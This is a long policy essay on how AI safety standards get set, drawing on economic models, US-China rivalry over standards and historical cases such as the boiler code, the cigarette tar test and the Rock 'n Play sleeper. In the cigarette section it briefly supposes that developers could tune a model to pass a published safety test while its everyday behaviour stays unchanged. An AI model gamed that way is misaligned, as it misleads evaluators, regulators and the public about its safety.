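There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law. Maxwell and his colleagues found that firms cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. The American chemical industry created a safety programme, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to Lyon, one of the programme's main aims was to forestall excessive government intervention.

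He is more worried about voluntary programmes that governments run themselves. If companies expect a mild programme to replace a defeated bill, they have more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate themselves. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed energy taxes, dropped them by June under political pressure, and later that year turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes.

A single company's voluntary action can instead lead to stricter rules. When DuPont volunteered in 1988 to stop making ozone-depleting chemicals, it showed regulators that alternatives were affordable, and governments tightened the international agreement limiting them two years later. An AI developer that adopted a demanding standard on its own might likewise make a strict law easier to pass.

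Government can also influence how strictly an industry enforces its own rules. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models self-regulatory organisations, which an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members. In the model, the organisation decides how often to investigate members for cheating customers and how heavily to punish offenders. Without government oversight, it investigates less than customers would want. The threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in.

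For example, suppose customers want the organisation to check 30 per cent of sales, while its members prefer 10 per cent. If the government would start its own investigations at any rate below 20 per cent, the organisation checks 20 per cent. A weaker government threat would lead it to check fewer. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports an experiment whose results matched the model's predictions. One of these was that oversight can largely offset the industry's market power, even when the government investigates less efficiently than the organisation.

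In a later model by the same three economists (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*), an industry's own investigations can displace the penalties of a bad reputation and leave customers worse off. Buyers of AI might similarly look less closely at a developer's safety record once the developer holds a certificate.

Both models are about enforcing rules against cheating, so they are little help in deciding who should draft a technical test. But they suggest that industry rules will be stricter where a government is able and willing to act. A government can act only if its officials understand the tests well enough to recognise a weak one.

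### Why a weak first text could last

A low first standard would matter less if the committee could easily raise it later. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the classic account of why that might be difficult, the economic historian Paul David argued that the standard typewriter keyboard survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought machines to match. Each group had reason to stay with the layout as long as the other did. The machines and skills already tied to a standard are called its installed base.

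W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose between technologies one after another, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Early choices can determine which one wins, even if the other would have been better in the long run.

The same thing could happen with two safety standards. Suppose the lenient one is worth 5 to its first adopter and 1 more for each company that has already adopted it. The strict one starts at 2 and gains 2 for each earlier adopter, perhaps because buyers trust its certificate more once they know it. The first company compares 5 with 2 and picks the lenient standard. The second compares 6 with 2, the third 7 with 2, and so on. Each company makes the best choice available at the time, and nobody ever picks the strict standard.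 Yet if ten companies had all chosen the strict standard, the tenth would have got 20, compared with 14 if all ten had chosen the lenient one.

The QWERTY keyboard is a disputed example. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better rival layout was poor. If they are right, QWERTY may have lasted because it was good enough.

Companies can also escape the weaker standard by switching together. In the example, all ten would gain from a joint switch to the strict standard, and they could arrange it through a standards committee. In a 1988 model by Farrell and Garth Saloner, committees are more likely than market competition to reach a high-value agreement, though they usually take longer. A government or a large buyer could also force the switch by refusing the old certificate. But the companies in this example gain only if buyers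 reward the stricter standard. If the benefits go mainly to people other than the buyers, companies have little reason to arrange a switch themselves.

One early choice in AI standards has already proved awkward to undo. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO approach, a bank whose lending system wrongly rejects some applicants could weigh the harm to them against its own opportunities for profit. The expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it alongside a law. By then, the expert said, there was a "whole history of AI standards that use an inappropriate definition of risk".

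This shows how an early text can shape later ones, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in. According to the expert, the definition lasted because nobody on the international committee objected to it, not because anyone had tried to replace it and found that too difficult.

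## The case that rivalry between states decides the result

On a third view, companies in standards bodies pursue their governments' strategies as well as their own interest in making sales and avoiding regulation. The safety baseline then depends on which country gets its text adopted and what that country wanted from it. Xu's *A Transatlantic Approach to Global Technology Standards Competition with China?* describes how American policymakers have come to see Chinese industrial policy as a way to use economic ties as a weapon.

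A government might want a strict standard, a lenient one or simply one that suits its own manufacturers, so rivalry could make the baseline stricter or more lenient. Some researchers also doubt that governments steer their companies' engineers much.

### What the three governments want

The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 promised support for research and for American participation in standards bodies, left the private sector in the lead, and warned that strategic competitors were trying to tilt international standards in their favour. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said more bluntly that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it called for American diplomats to counter authoritarian influence in the international bodies. It also objected to international proposals for burdensome regulation,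 so if American diplomats succeeded, safety standards would not necessarily be stricter.

China's government treats standards as part of industrial policy. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, describe a national plan to reshape a wide range of standards. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, the plan describes standards as a tool for upgrading industry and seeks closer cooperation on them with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. It also aims for 85 per cent of Chinese standards to match international ones, a target Sheehan and Feldgoise consider unrealistic. Meeting it would mean adopting many standards that other countries wrote. An earlier and better-known project, China Standards 2035, recommended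 a larger role for industry within a system guided by the state, but officials fought over it and never fully adopted it.

The European Commission's strategy of February 2022 ties standards to European values and technological sovereignty. It led to a rule that delegates from European national standards bodies must take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. Before that, foreign companies could vote on them directly in ETSI, the European telecommunications body. The European strategy has the clearest connection to safety, because harmonised standards support laws on health, safety and fundamental rights. The American and Chinese strategies mostly concern technological leadership and markets.

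### Whether companies carry out national strategy

Sheehan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found little sign of widespread Chinese manipulation. They reviewed answers from 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, to a US government inquiry about Chinese participation in standards. One described a case of undue influence and two more asserted that the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the organisations may have held back for fear of retaliation in China or an overreaction in Washington, but American standards professionals told them much the same in private.

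*Will China Set Global Tech Standards?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that Beijing's interest in standards mainly gives Chinese organisations more means and more reason to take part. Chinese companies did coordinate on 5G mobile networks, but they also had a technical advantage there, and CSET considers the case an exception.

At least one case is awkward for the sceptics. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had instructions to vote for the proposal from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. Such instructions are much better evidence of a national strategy than a company promoting a standard that fits its own products, which it would do even without one.

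Sheehan and Feldgoise also argue that manipulation seldom works, because a bad text has to get through a committee that decides by consensus, and companies then have to choose to use it. Many companies ignore standards from ITU-T, the ITU's standardisation arm, because they don't trust its procedures. A committee that can't agree may also publish several options and let the market choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did.

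This reassurance is weaker for safety than for shipping containers. A manufacturer suffers if it adopts a bad container standard, but a permissive surveillance standard may give a police force exactly what it wants while harming the people on camera. Governments can also write a standard into law, as Sheehan and Feldgoise note the European Union and China sometimes do with their domestic standards.

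The sceptics worry more about what the US government might do in response. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues in *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) that the open, industry-led system turns American innovation into influence over standards.

ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023) describes how American trade restrictions split SPEC, a nonprofit that makes software for rating the energy efficiency of servers. SPEC has about 140 member companies, including Intel, Dell and Microsoft. Huawei and other Chinese companies left after the restrictions made their participation legally doubtful. The Commerce Department took more than two years to issue guidance, which was still unclear. It did not confirm until 2023 that the Chinese companies could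 rejoin, and they had not done so by that August. If a group that writes safety tests for AI split in the same way, it would lose the engineers who know Chinese models best, and the two countries might develop tests whose results nobody could compare.

### How rivalry could lower the baseline, or raise it

Rivalry between states encourages haste because the first serious text has an advantage. A government that expects its rival to publish in a year has little use for a thorough draft that takes three. It may prefer to publish a thin text now and leave the hard requirements for a later edition.

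Subsidies can make this worse. The Chinese government pays companies to submit proposals to international bodies, and Sheehan and Feldgoise write that this has produced a large number of poor ones. Suppose an office has 12 months of staff time. A thorough proposal takes six months and has an 80 per cent chance of becoming a standard, while a thin one takes one month and has a 20 per cent chance.

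| | Proposals in a year | Standards expected |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough drafts | 2 | 1.6 |
| Thin drafts | 12 | 2.4 |

The thin drafts outnumber the others among both proposals and finished standards, so a subsidy for each proposal or each finished standard would favour them even if none of them improved safety.

Trade law favours international standards, which gives states another reason to pick a friendly forum. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, China can push a domestic standard through ITU-T and then require it at home as the "international" standard, which puts foreign companies at a disadvantage. Such a standard can matter even if nobody outside China wants it.

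But rivals also read each other's drafts closely. An American engineer has good reason to look for flaws in a Chinese company's proposal, and vice versa. Under ISO's rules, a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a hostile voter has to raise a specific objection, which the committee can use to improve the text.

Countries might also compete for trust. Suppose a hospital in Kenya is choosing between an American and a Chinese model and doubts both governments' assurances. The developer with the more convincing safety evidence could win the contract, and certification to a demanding international standard would be more convincing than certification to a domestic one. Chinese and American companies have already written some AI testing standards together, so rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation.

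Both of these effects have limits. Rivals scrutinise whatever might hurt their own interests, so they may not challenge a risk to the public. If American and Chinese developers would both rather avoid an expensive test, neither side has much reason to complain when a standard omits it. Rivals also have to attend the meetings to raise objections.

### The ITU's facial-recognition draft

In late 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies were shaping surveillance standards at the ITU (summarised in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*). The telecommunications equipment maker ZTE, the security camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

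The draft on facial recognition required systems to keep a database of people's facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. It also suggested that police could use the systems to examine people in public spaces, employers could check attendance, and the authorities could find fugitives by comparing a national wanted list with a database of the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that this went beyond technical specifications into policy. The drafters expected to finish by the end of the year and then use a fast-track approval process.

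Few outsiders could have objected earlier. The ITU restricts access to the October 2019 version of *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance* to people with an ITU account. Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group Article 19 says in Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". European and North American companies put much of their standards work into other bodies, such as the IEEE and the groups that write internet and mobile-network standards.

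Critics expected the texts to matter most in poorer countries. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, said that African states tend to go along with proposals from China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* adds that China could claim a UN seal of approval for its products, and that surveillance systems would be hard to replace once poorer countries had built them. Axios also reasonably questions whether a standards body is the right place to settle a human rights dispute. An MP3 standard, for example, makes a file play on any device but doesn't govern what people may record.

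The leaked draft never became a standard. It was probably *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, which the ITU's work programme lists as discontinued. The subject and dates match, and one of its two editors, Yuan Zhang, shares a name with the China Telecom employee who later co-chaired the group that wrote the draft. In March 2020 the ITU moved the draft to its traditional approval process, under which it consults member states before approving a text. In April 2021 the group agreed to stop work on it.

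That sequence fits the idea that scrutiny by other governments can block a bad text. But the ITU gives no reason for the decision, and press coverage or pressure from human rights groups may have mattered more than rival states. The companies may also have lost interest.

A Chinese domestic standard makes the scrutiny explanation more plausible. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that the standard, passed in November 2020, has systems sort faces by skin colour, with the options "white, black, yellow, brown, other". The surveillance-industry publication IPVM identified Yitu, a Chinese facial-recognition company, as a co-author. Dahua denied involvement. China therefore adopted a requirement much like the one that failed at the ITU, through a domestic process in which no foreign government had a say.

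Several neighbouring texts did get through the ITU:

- In May 2019 it published *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), on analysing large amounts of video to find footage, detect events and make predictions.
- In November 2019 it approved a general standard, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019), which is still in force.
- In January 2022, as the meeting summary from ITU (2022) records, the same group completed texts on home surveillance and on the architecture of "intelligent" video surveillance. Zhang and a Beijing university researcher chaired it.
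- In December 2022 came *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), which classifies and grades what cameras can analyse.

These texts cover how surveillance systems work and what they can do. Their titles and stated scope don't mention race, and it would be unfair to treat them as renamed versions of the abandoned draft. They show that the group's broader programme continued after one failure.

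There is little evidence that importing countries used any of these texts. The *South China Morning Post* cites a 2019 Carnegie count in which Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, and Biometric Update mentions Uganda's purchase of Huawei cameras with facial recognition. But countries can buy this equipment without adopting an ITU standard. A source close to the ITU said that its draft on smart street lights closely matched a ZTE product. If so, buyers of that product would get the design even if they had never heard of the standard.

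Sheehan and Feldgoise looked for documented cases in which Chinese companies used standards to lock in Belt and Road countries and found only a handful, all involving railways. Chinese financing for a railway often requires Chinese standards, and the country may then depend on Chinese companies for maintenance. They acknowledge that other cases may have gone unreported. The critics' prediction about surveillance standards in poorer countries therefore has little documented evidence to support it so far.

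### Surveillance in mobile-network standards

Western companies and governments have also written surveillance into technical standards. The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it. A carrier that follows an industry standard for interception complies with this requirement. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile-network standards, has a group on "lawful interception", in which European and American companies have worked alongside government agencies.

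An interception standard sets out how a carrier hands over particular communications once an authority has a legal right to them, whereas the ITU draft would have had systems record the race of people passing a camera. But the comparison still shows that scrutiny by rivals fails when governments on every side want police to have a capability, because none of them has reason to keep it out of a standard. Objections then have to come from people outside government and industry, who are the least likely to be at the meeting.

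### What a count of standards measures

Governments often cite numbers to show who is winning. On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water management. The regulator worked with leading companies and research institutions, which supports the idea that Chinese companies and the state pursue standards together.

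It is much weaker evidence about safety. "Led the development" could cover a published standard or an unfinished draft, and a demanding text counts the same as one that requires almost nothing. Most of the 78 are for particular sectors, where a standard may have little to do with safety. For example, the AI texts covered in ITU's *Executive summary* (2026) of a July meeting included ones on spotting faults in solar farms, inspecting electricity substations and how AI agents work together. All of these may be useful, but none limits what a dangerous model can do.

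The total is also less striking given how quickly some standards bodies work. At a two-week meeting in January 2022, the ITU's multimedia group sent 29 texts for approval and started 27 new projects. Only some of these involved AI, but a country that concentrated on such a group could accumulate standards quickly.

The regulator also announced a guideline on generative AI that China developed with several other countries. It covers risks such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models, and the regulator called it the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. The text is still a proposal, but China already has domestic rules on the subject, and it would matter a good deal if their requirements became international.

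Data on leadership posts have similar problems. By Sheehan and Feldgoise's figures, China took part in 465 of ISO's technical committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 in 2021, behind only the United Kingdom and Germany. It ran the secretariats of 69 committees in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016. That put it sixth, after Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. By these numbers, China is a large and growing participant in ISO but does not dominate it.

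ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) criticises American security officials for treating the growing number of Chinese submissions as growing influence. ITIF argues that people pay attention to participation mainly because it is easy to count. The facial-recognition draft, for example, failed even though the state-owned China Telecom was one of its backers and came to co-chair the group that wrote it. Better measures of influence on the safety baseline would be how many of the 78 standards require something developers would not otherwise have done, and how many companies outside China follow them.

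### OpenAI's proposal and the leaders' statement

Two proposals in September 2026 showed that the United States and China aren't the only sides in this argument. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, has a section headed "The United States should lead". It focuses on frontier models and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors.

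Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that standard-setting would run through the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, national industry bodies and a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries. The standards could cover how much research AI does on its own inside a company, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. They would not favour any company or country, and they would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

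OpenAI uses the language of national strategy elsewhere. *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* describes an American standard as the foundation of a "US-led global AI framework", and *Keeping America out in front on AI* expresses the hope that American standards will become a model for other democracies. OpenAI may be carrying its government's strategy abroad, but companies also help to write that strategy, so they can follow it without giving up much. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reports that industry recommendations will heavily inform how Washington coordinates with China on AI risk.

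An earlier version of OpenAI's idea gave countries and companies a stronger reason to comply. In July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would give participants access to the technology if they followed the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Losing access to the best models could be a serious penalty for a country that depends on them, but it would be a much weaker one for a rival with good models of its own, such as China. For China, direct talks may matter more. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, notes that Washington was exploring a hotline with Beijing that same week.

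Also on 21 September, the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reached certain capability levels.

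*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not. Countries without a leading developer have less to lose from a strict rule, which may be partly why they found it easier to ask for one. They also have less power to enforce it, although the European Union can make rules for anyone who sells in its market.

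The two camps overlap. Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore all signed the statement and have institutes in the network that OpenAI wants to build on. If the American government adopted OpenAI's plan, half of those ten countries would enter the talks having already asked for the mandatory testing that the plan leaves out.

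## What company-led safety standards did in other industries

Companies wrote safety rules long before AI models existed. Optimists about company-led standards cite the American boiler code and the nuclear industry's own inspectorate, while critics cite the test for cigarette tar and a standard for infant sleepers. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers some support to both sides.

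### The boiler code

Steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century. In the United States, 170 boiler explosions killed 259 people and injured 555 in 1880, according to an insurer's count published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881). *Steam*, an engineering book of the period, lists 198 explosions for 1887. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

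Massachusetts regulated boilers before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the code that usually gets the credit for ending boiler explosions. In March 1905, a boiler blew up in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state passed a boiler law in 1907, and a five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote the detailed rules. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published the first edition of its code, dated 1914, in 1915. The society's histories disagree about who set up the Massachusetts board. *The True Harnessing of Steam* credits ASME, while *140 Years and Counting* credits the state. Either way, Massachusetts had legally binding boiler rules years before the national code existed. ASME's code did more to spread a strict rule than to create one, much as DuPont did with the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals.

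The rules set real limits. The Massachusetts text, for example, capped the pressure in cast-iron boilers at 25 pounds per square inch. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules for their engines. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The objectors did not stop the code, which manufacturers helped write along with boiler users and other engineers.

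Insurers had an interest in safer boilers because they paid for the damage when boilers exploded. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, and its inspectors set high standards for construction, according to the trade magazine Design World. But inspectors could not find every defect. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who blamed the Brockton explosion on "a defect that was impossible to discover". If an inspector can't see a flaw in a finished boiler, the rules have to cover how the manufacturer builds it.

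States enforced ASME's boiler code, mostly through law. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code. State inspectors formed a joint organisation, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

Boiler deaths fell substantially. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent In 2000* (2001) reports 14 deaths in 2000, when the country was far larger. It attributes almost 90 per cent of that year's incidents to human error, mainly in operation and maintenance, as one would expect if the rules on design and construction had worked.

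Still, 120 years separate those two death counts, and in that time steel improved and electric motors replaced many steam engines. Similarly, boiler explosions on steamboats dropped sharply after the federal government began to regulate them, but steamboat travel had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. The code probably deserves a good part of the credit for safer boilers, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

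### The nuclear operators' institute

After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. The operators fund the institute, which sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect each site. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral, because the industry wanted to learn from the nuclear navy's safety record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* credits much of INPO's effectiveness to its work with ordinary staff, managers and top executives.

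*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the main study of INPO and draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a surprising success for self-regulation after it.

His title refers to the operators' shared fate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors also have to contribute. If the excess were $300 million and 100 reactors shared the bill, the owners would pay $3 million per reactor. Careful operators therefore have good reason to want careless ones inspected. Devanney, a commentator who is scathing about the federal regulator, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

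The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also mattered. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

It is hard to say how many accidents INPO prevented. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns were very rare before then too, and regulation became stricter around the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against nuclear plants and to the regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. Rees's interviews are good evidence that plants changed how they worked, but they don't show how much of the change was due to INPO rather than the NRC, and the two may have worked only in combination.

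### The cigarette test

For decades, cigarette packs in many countries carried figures for tar and nicotine. The figures came from an ISO method in which a machine drew puffs of a fixed size and duration from each cigarette. ISO's tobacco committee based its standards on the work of CORESTA, a research organisation that tobacco companies dominate.

Lawsuits later forced the companies to release their internal papers. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee described CORESTA as "100% controlled by the industry" and put the industry's share of the ISO committee at about 80 per cent. The employee wrote that the best way to work with the two was to do all the technical work in CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. Apart from two people from the secretariat, only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting said they represented a national standards body.

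The standard specified how to measure tar but didn't limit how much a cigarette could contain. Its test also didn't reflect how people smoke. Companies put tiny holes in their filters, so the test machine drew in fresh air with the smoke and recorded less tar. Smokers covered many of the holes with their lips or fingers and inhaled more tar than the pack indicated. British American Tobacco sold Barclay, a cigarette with four air channels around the filter, as having 1 milligram of tar, but it delivered 5 milligrams when the channels were blocked.

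Philip Morris objected to Barclay's figure and fought with Barclay's maker about it at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. In 1989 the two companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new test for filters with channels and that the measurement of ordinary ventilated filters would stay the same. Philip Morris had challenged only the flaw that helped its competitor, not the one that helped both companies.

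The test became more important when governments relied on it. European law limited cigarettes to 15 milligrams of tar, and companies responded by changing how they measured it. According to a 1993 Philip Morris memo, an industry team combined several testing procedures into a new ISO method that gave readings about 1 milligram lower. The measured tar in Marlboros sold in Europe fell from about 15.5 milligrams to about 14.5, although, according to the memo, "no product change ever took place". Government laboratories in some countries checked the figures on the packs, but even a correct machine reading was a poor guide to what smokers were inhaling.

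In 2000 the European Union prepared to lower its tar limits and again relied on ISO's methods, because there was no other international standard. Canada had meanwhile modified the test to include more intense smoking. Better methods were possible, so this looks more like lock-in than the QWERTY keyboard, which is a disputed example. But the main obstacle seems to have been the lack of an international alternative, which is a little different from high switching costs.

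Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, rejects much of this account. He accuses critics of quoting a few company memos selectively and disputes their claim that the industry developed the method on its own. He may be right about the companies' motives, which are hard to judge from scattered memos. But a machine that left the filter holes open would have underestimated the tar even if the committee behind it was honest.

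"Light" cigarettes brought no health benefit, but the standard gave companies an official-looking figure to use in selling them. Nobody knows how many people kept smoking because that figure reassured them. AI developers could do something similar without intending to deceive anyone, by tuning a model until it passes a published safety test while its behaviour in ordinary use stays much the same.

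### The infant sleeper

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, despite medical advice that babies should sleep flat. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) describes how the product got a safety standard that suited it.

In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, proposed a maximum angle of five degrees for infant sleep products. Fisher-Price asked the agency to accommodate its Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper. The CPSC then left inclined sleepers out of its rule and suggested that ASTM International, a private standards body, cover them in a separate standard. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote it. The standard was published in May 2015 with a limit of 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play.

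ASTM has no written explanation for that number. CPSC officials recalled that early discussions started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and then allowed a margin for safety. But a 2006 study in the *British Medical Journal* had warned that babies who sleep in car seats could develop life-threatening breathing problems.

To prevent manufacturers from dominating a committee, ASTM limits their employees to half of its members. The limit does not apply to consultants or testing laboratories, even those that depend on manufacturers for business. The CPSC could not overrule the committee. It later gained a vote on ASTM standards, but one of its senior officials confirmed that a committee can still go ahead despite the agency's concerns.

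Federal law also made it likely that a weak voluntary standard would become mandatory. The CPSC's mandatory standards for infant products must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary ones, unless the agency concludes that a stricter rule would reduce the risk further. In 2017 the CPSC proposed to make the 30-degree limit federal law. Good Morning America reported that Fisher-Price later cited that proposal in its defence.

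Fisher-Price sold 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays in the ten years the product was on the market, and more than 50 infants died in them. The company denied that the product had caused any of the deaths. Its consultants calculated that the risk of death was lower than in cribs and bassinets, but the CPSC did not accept the comparison, partly because the consultants had undercounted the second-hand cribs in use. In September 2019 a team led by the biomechanics researcher Erin Mannen concluded that none of the inclined products it had evaluated were safe for sleep. A baby who rolled over in one would tire faster than on a flat surface and could suffocate.

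The standard did not exist before 2015, so it can't explain the earlier deaths. Its main effect was probably to help keep the product on sale. Fisher-Price was already using standards as reassurance in 2013. When a paediatrician warned that year that the sleeper was unsafe, the company replied that it complied with "all applicable standards", although there was no standard for inclined sleepers until 2015.

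The law restricts what the CPSC can reveal about a named manufacturer, and the public learned about the deaths because the agency inadvertently gave its data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* in early 2019. Fisher-Price recalled the product within days of learning that the magazine would publish. The CPSC announced a federal standard for infant sleep products in 2021, and it took effect in June 2022 (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022).

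Of the five cases, this one supports the critics most clearly. A public authority had proposed five degrees, a committee led by the manufacturer chose 30, and the authority then came close to adopting 30 itself. Canada had also shown that a stricter course was possible when it stopped Fisher-Price from selling the product as a sleeper in 2011.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster, is the only one of the five with good statistics comparing the performance of members and non-members. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so researchers can check whether members cleaned up faster than other companies.

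The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. The trade association required every member to take part and to send in an annual self-assessment signed by the member's chief executive. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

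King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Adding up the pounds of chemicals that a plant released would treat food colouring like chlorine gas, so they weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here e is the number of pounds of each chemical released, and w is the weight given to that chemical. King and Lenox took the weights from the federal rules on accidental spills, which require emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic but only after 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Arsenic therefore has a weight of 1, and isopropyl alcohol has a weight of 1/5,000. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 2 = 12. They then compared each plant's score with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

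Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some statistical models. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990, when the programme was under way, only non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. They acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

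A more general problem with comparing members and non-members is that companies choose whether to join. A company may join because it has trouble cutting pollution and wants help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. It may also join because it was going to clean up anyway, which would make the programme look better than it is. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to avoid this problem by using influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant in question. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If Dow faces political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, and all its plants then become members. But pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases, so if those releases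 do change, the programme is a likely cause.

Using this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year on average, so joining offset almost four years of average reductions. The method assumes that a company's plants don't share cleaner technology. If Dow develops a better process in New Jersey and installs it in Louisiana, the comparison is no longer valid.

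The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which used data on 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

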